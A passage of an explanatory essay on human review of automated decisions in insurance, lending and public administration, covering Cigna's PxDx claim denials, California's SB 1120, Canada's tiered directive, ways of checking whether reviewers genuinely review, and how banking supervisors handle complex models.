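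No court has yet decided what Cigna's doctors did. In August 2026 the two sides reported in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They asked to question Cigna's last company witness in mid-October. The patients would then file their arguments for a class action on 29 October, and briefing would continue until March 2027. A parallel case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

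The California statute behind the unfair competition claim allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, expressly applies the same principle to artificial intelligence and other software. Health plans may use such tools, but only a qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers reviews after treatment as well as before it.

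SB 1120 was passed after the denials of 2022 and did not cover them. It does not restrict the kind of model used, and it lets software approve care without a doctor's review, which keeps the workload down. It sets no minimum review time, but it requires the doctor to consider each patient's history, and a doctor who clicked through 50 files in ten seconds could not plausibly claim to have done that.

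Patients also pay for this protection. The judge in the Cigna case observed that Californians can no longer get a lower premium by accepting decisions from somebody or something other than a licensed professional. He made this point to show that the older statute regulates insurance, but it also fairly describes the cost of any rule that requires human review.

### What an interpretable model costs

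Rudin accepts that an interpretable model can take considerable computing and specialist knowledge to build. Most of that work is done once, while the work of review grows with every decision. Suppose three specialists need a year, or 4,800 hours in total, to build and validate a good scorecard. Officers at the large lender would spend that many hours reviewing 19,200 applications, which arrive in less than a month. An agency with 2,000 cases a year would take almost ten years to spend 4,800 hours on review, so it may do better to let people decide without any model.

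The comparison assumes that the scorecard replaces reviews. Where Article 22 of the GDPR requires a person to take part in each decision, the lender pays for both the scorecard and the reviews. The lender also has to retest the scorecard when the economy or its customers change. A deep model needs these tests too, but a lender that updates a scorecard must also keep the new version short and ask experts in the field to read it.

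A readable rule can be easier to game. A clinic that knew which diagnoses PxDx accepts for a vitamin D test could put one of them on every bill. Cigna lets doctors resubmit claims that had the wrong code, and an honest correction looks the same on paper as a false one. An insurer could show the full list only to its reviewers and its regulator, and give each patient only the reason for her own result. But a billing company with thousands of patients could reconstruct much of the list from the letters those patients receive. Deep models do not fully prevent gaming either, because people can learn by trial and error which claims succeed.

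Some uses of automation would end, because giving up deep models reduces accuracy much more on images and free text than on loans. An agency that could not use a deep model might have to pay people to do the reading. Reading 1,000 letters a day at five minutes each would take 12 people.

### Combining a person's judgement with the model's output

Legislatures and organizations that use both safeguards have to decide how to combine a person's judgement with a model's output. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, argues that there are fewer workable ways to combine them when the model is opaque. She compares two kinds of rule from criminal law. In many American states, a driver above a certain blood alcohol level counts as intoxicated, and below it a court weighs the evidence. A judge can apply that limit without knowing why it was set at that level. American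 judges also receive a recommended sentencing range, from which they may depart, but to do so sensibly they have to know which factors the recommendation already reflects.

Ana's officer has the second problem if she tries to adjust the model's 14%. Suppose she learns that Ana changed jobs last month and thinks this makes default more likely. If the 14% already reflects the job change, adding something for it would count it twice, but otherwise she would be wrong to leave it out. Strandburg wants rulemakers to specify how the two parts combine, because different methods can lead to very different outcomes.

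Each of the four combinations below avoids some of the cost of reviewing everything, and each leaves some people without protection.

### An interpretable model with review on appeal

The cheapest combination uses a scorecard to make the decisions and gives each refused applicant the reasons and the right to a human review. If the large lender refuses 300 people a day and 5% appeal, its officers have 15 appeals a day to review. At 45 minutes each, two officers can handle them and have time to telephone everyone who appeals.

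The weak point is that few people appeal, and reviewers can correct only the wrongful refusals that are appealed. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If only 5% of wrongly refused people appeal, even perfect reviewers leave 95% of wrongful refusals in place. PBS News Hour reports that customers of American health insurers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021, and that most of the explanations they received were vague.

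Other figures suggest that appeals are worth making. A congressional committee examined requests for approval before treatment in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which serve mainly older people. Patients appealed about one denial in five, ProPublica reports, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Out of 1,000 denials, that is about 160 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 800 unappealed denials would have been reversed, but the share is probably below 80%, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

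A letter with specific reasons may persuade more people to appeal, but it does little to help someone who accepts an unfair rule because the letter makes it look official. The first decision is also solely automated, so in the EU the lender must rely on one of Article 22's exceptions.

### A deep model that passes on uncertain cases

A lender with a deep model could let it decide clear cases and send the rest to officers. With a limit of 10%, the model might approve anyone below 5% and refuse anyone above 15%, and officers would decide the cases in between. If 200 of the 1,000 daily applications fall in that range, the reviews take 50 hours and the lender needs eight officers instead of 36.

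Ana, at 14%, would reach an officer. But if the other customer had missed three payments and all three had ended up in Ana's file, the model might estimate her risk at 40% and refuse her automatically. The false entries move her estimate further from the limit, so the worst mistakes in the data are the least likely to reach a person. An estimate close to the limit means that the information in the file is balanced between approval and refusal, whether or not it is true.

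If the model makes 80 errors a day and 50 of them are outside the range, officers who make no mistakes can still correct only 30, a catch rate of 37.5%. The officers also get the cases where the lender gains least from a better forecast, because near the limit the lender expects to do about equally well whether it approves or refuses. The result still matters as much to these applicants as to any others.

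The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will refer unusual cases to a person. Systems are often poor at detecting cases they can't handle, and even one that detects high uncertainty may have no way to alert a person. The EDPS gives the example of Babylon Health's symptom checker, which the British health service used. In 2018 the regulator raised concerns that the checker had missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. A patient who receives reassuring advice has no particular reason to ask for a doctor.

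Part of the remedy is to use triggers besides the model's estimate. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert an official when income records conflict with the applicant's declaration. A lender could similarly alert an officer when two documents conflict, the applicant disputes an entry, or a file looks unlike any in the training data. The lender should also send officers a random sample of the confident decisions, since it cannot otherwise find out how many are wrong.

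### A deep model that finds facts for an interpretable model

In this combination, a deep model reads images or text and fills in a form, and an interpretable model decides from the form. For example, the deep model might read Ana's bank statements and record "missed payment in March". The interpretable model, a table of points, then subtracts 40 points, as it would if a clerk had typed the entry. The deep model does the reading, for which there is no good interpretable substitute, and Ana can still object to the 40 points.

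The explanation accurately reflects how the table reached its result, but the facts in it may be false. If the deep model reads each of ten entries correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, about 18% of forms will contain at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes will not change the result. To find those that do, the lender can store the page and line from which the model took each entry, and show Ana the completed form before the table calculates the result. She doesn't need to understand neural networks to say that the payment in line 12 was not hers.

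This works only for entries that a person can compare with a document. The model might infer an entry such as "applicant seems unreliable" from the tone of a letter, and a reviewer would have no specific line to check. That entry is as opaque as another company's score on a scorecard. A legislature would have to limit the deep model to facts that somebody else could verify.

A form also leaves out any information it has no box for, even if the deep model has read that information correctly. PxDx uses no deep model but has the same fault, because it compares codes rather than patients' records. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they received lacked basic information such as the patient's gender.

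### Tiers by stakes

A government can also require more protection where a mistake would do more harm. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, does this for administrative decisions by federal departments. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. These range from level I, for decisions with minor, easily reversed effects, to level IV, for those with very serious and irreversible effects. The system may decide without a person at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Duties to explain results and to have outside experts examine the system also increase with the level.

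The directive concentrates reviewers where they matter most, and unlike a list of permitted models, it need not name any technology. But the department that wants to use a system also answers the questionnaire, and it saves money if the answers lead to level II. The directive also assigns one level to the whole system, although the harm can vary greatly from person to person. A benefit payment that arrives two weeks late is a brief and reversible problem for most recipients, but one of them may lose her flat.

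Dividing a process into steps can also hide the stakes. Suppose a tool only sorts applications into "routine" and "complex", and officials refuse nearly all of the complex ones. The department might rate the sorting as a minor administrative step, although the tool largely decides the outcome, much as the SCHUFA score did. A rule that a person must decide at level III does not ensure that the person has 15 minutes to do it. Cigna's claims were each small enough for a low tier, but there were so many that the total harm could be great, which suggests that the number of people affected should count towards the level.

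### Checking whether review is real

All of these combinations depend on people doing their assigned reviews. Organizations can check this in several ways, but none is reliable alone.

A bank could estimate its catch rate with *seeded errors*, which are mistakes planted for reviewers to find. Airports have long used them in X-ray screening. The EDPS describes software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she found them. This measures her attention and helps maintain it, because people who almost never see a real threat become less watchful.

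For the same reason, the results can mislead. If a bank runs the test for one week a year, officers may be alert that week because errors have suddenly become common. They may also learn to recognize the planted files, for instance because an invented applicant doesn't answer the phone unless the tester has arranged for someone to play her. For a realistic result, the bank has to plant errors at a low rate all year and remove the files before anyone sends a letter or issues a loan.

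*Override rates* are easier to collect. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask questions. It should only be treated as that, because good and bad reviewers can have almost the same override rate. A low rate can also reflect the employer's rules. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

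*Time per case* is most useful for identifying reviews that cannot have happened, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A high average is much weaker evidence that officers reviewed every file. An officer who spends one minute on each of nine files and 141 minutes on the tenth has an average of 15 minutes, and the 141 minutes may include breaks. If the bank sets a minimum, officers can leave the file open until the time has passed. The median and a log of which documents they opened would be more informative. It also helps to know what managers measure. Cigna gave its medical directors monthly spreadsheets of how many PxDx cases they had handled, and in Australia's Robodebt scheme, performance targets rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy.

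In a *blind second decision*, another officer decides a sample of old files from the original documents, without seeing the model's output or the first officer's decision. This comes closest to testing the review itself. Deciding 200 files at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours. In a sample of this size, a disagreement rate of 10% has a typical sampling error of about two percentage points.

Agreement between the two officers can still be due to chance. If each refuses 80% of applicants at random, they agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, so an agreement rate of 70% would be barely better than chance. They can also agree because they share a prejudice, or because the same document is missing from both copies of the file. When they disagree about a forecast, it is often impossible to say who was right.

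Any check that uses a sample may miss small groups. If 20 applicants a month have recently come from abroad and the bank checks 1% of its files, it will look at about two of them a year. The EDPS recommends representative samples, with more checks where the risk is high or the model's output is uncertain. It also notes that sampling usually finds errors after they have caused harm. A bank that finds an error should therefore search for earlier applicants affected by it and reopen their cases.

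The measures are more useful together. An override rate of 5% probably reflects genuine review if officers also find most of the seeded errors and usually reach the same result as a colleague who decides blind. If they miss the seeded errors and take 30 seconds, they are probably guessing. An outside auditor should run the tests, because the bank's own managers would have to pay for more officers if the results were bad.

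### How financial supervisors treat the choice

Banking supervisors have dealt with statistical models for decades, mainly because a bank that misjudges its borrowers can fail. They generally accept complex models but ask banks to justify and control them. In a 2021 discussion paper on machine learning, the European Banking Authority recommended that banks avoid complexity unless it significantly improves prediction. The recommendation resembles Rudin's proposal, but it concerns the models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, and refused applicants have no part in the procedure. EU capital rules also require banks to use human judgement alongside these models and to conduct reviews that aim to find and limit errors.

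*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) was published by the Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors worldwide and belongs partly to the Bank for International Settlements. *Managing explanations* observes that existing rules on model risk often require explainability only indirectly, for example by requiring a bank to validate and document its models. Banks struggle to meet these requirements with deep models, and post hoc methods do not fully solve the problem because their results can be inaccurate or unstable. The paper still suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model that performs better, provided the bank assesses and controls the risks.

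For models that determine a bank's capital, the paper considers stricter limits. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or apply an *output floor*. The international Basel rules already contain such a floor. When it is fully in force, a bank's own models may not reduce its measured risk below 72.5% of the standard method's result. If the standard method gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million, the bank must use €72.5 million. The floor limits the damage from a wrong model even if nobody understands the model.

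A capital floor protects a bank's depositors from a model's average error across thousands of loans. It does not protect Ana, who may have been refused a loan by mistake even if the bank's total is right. To protect her too, a supervisor would have to ask what share of the model's mistakes the loan officers catch, which capital rules do not cover.
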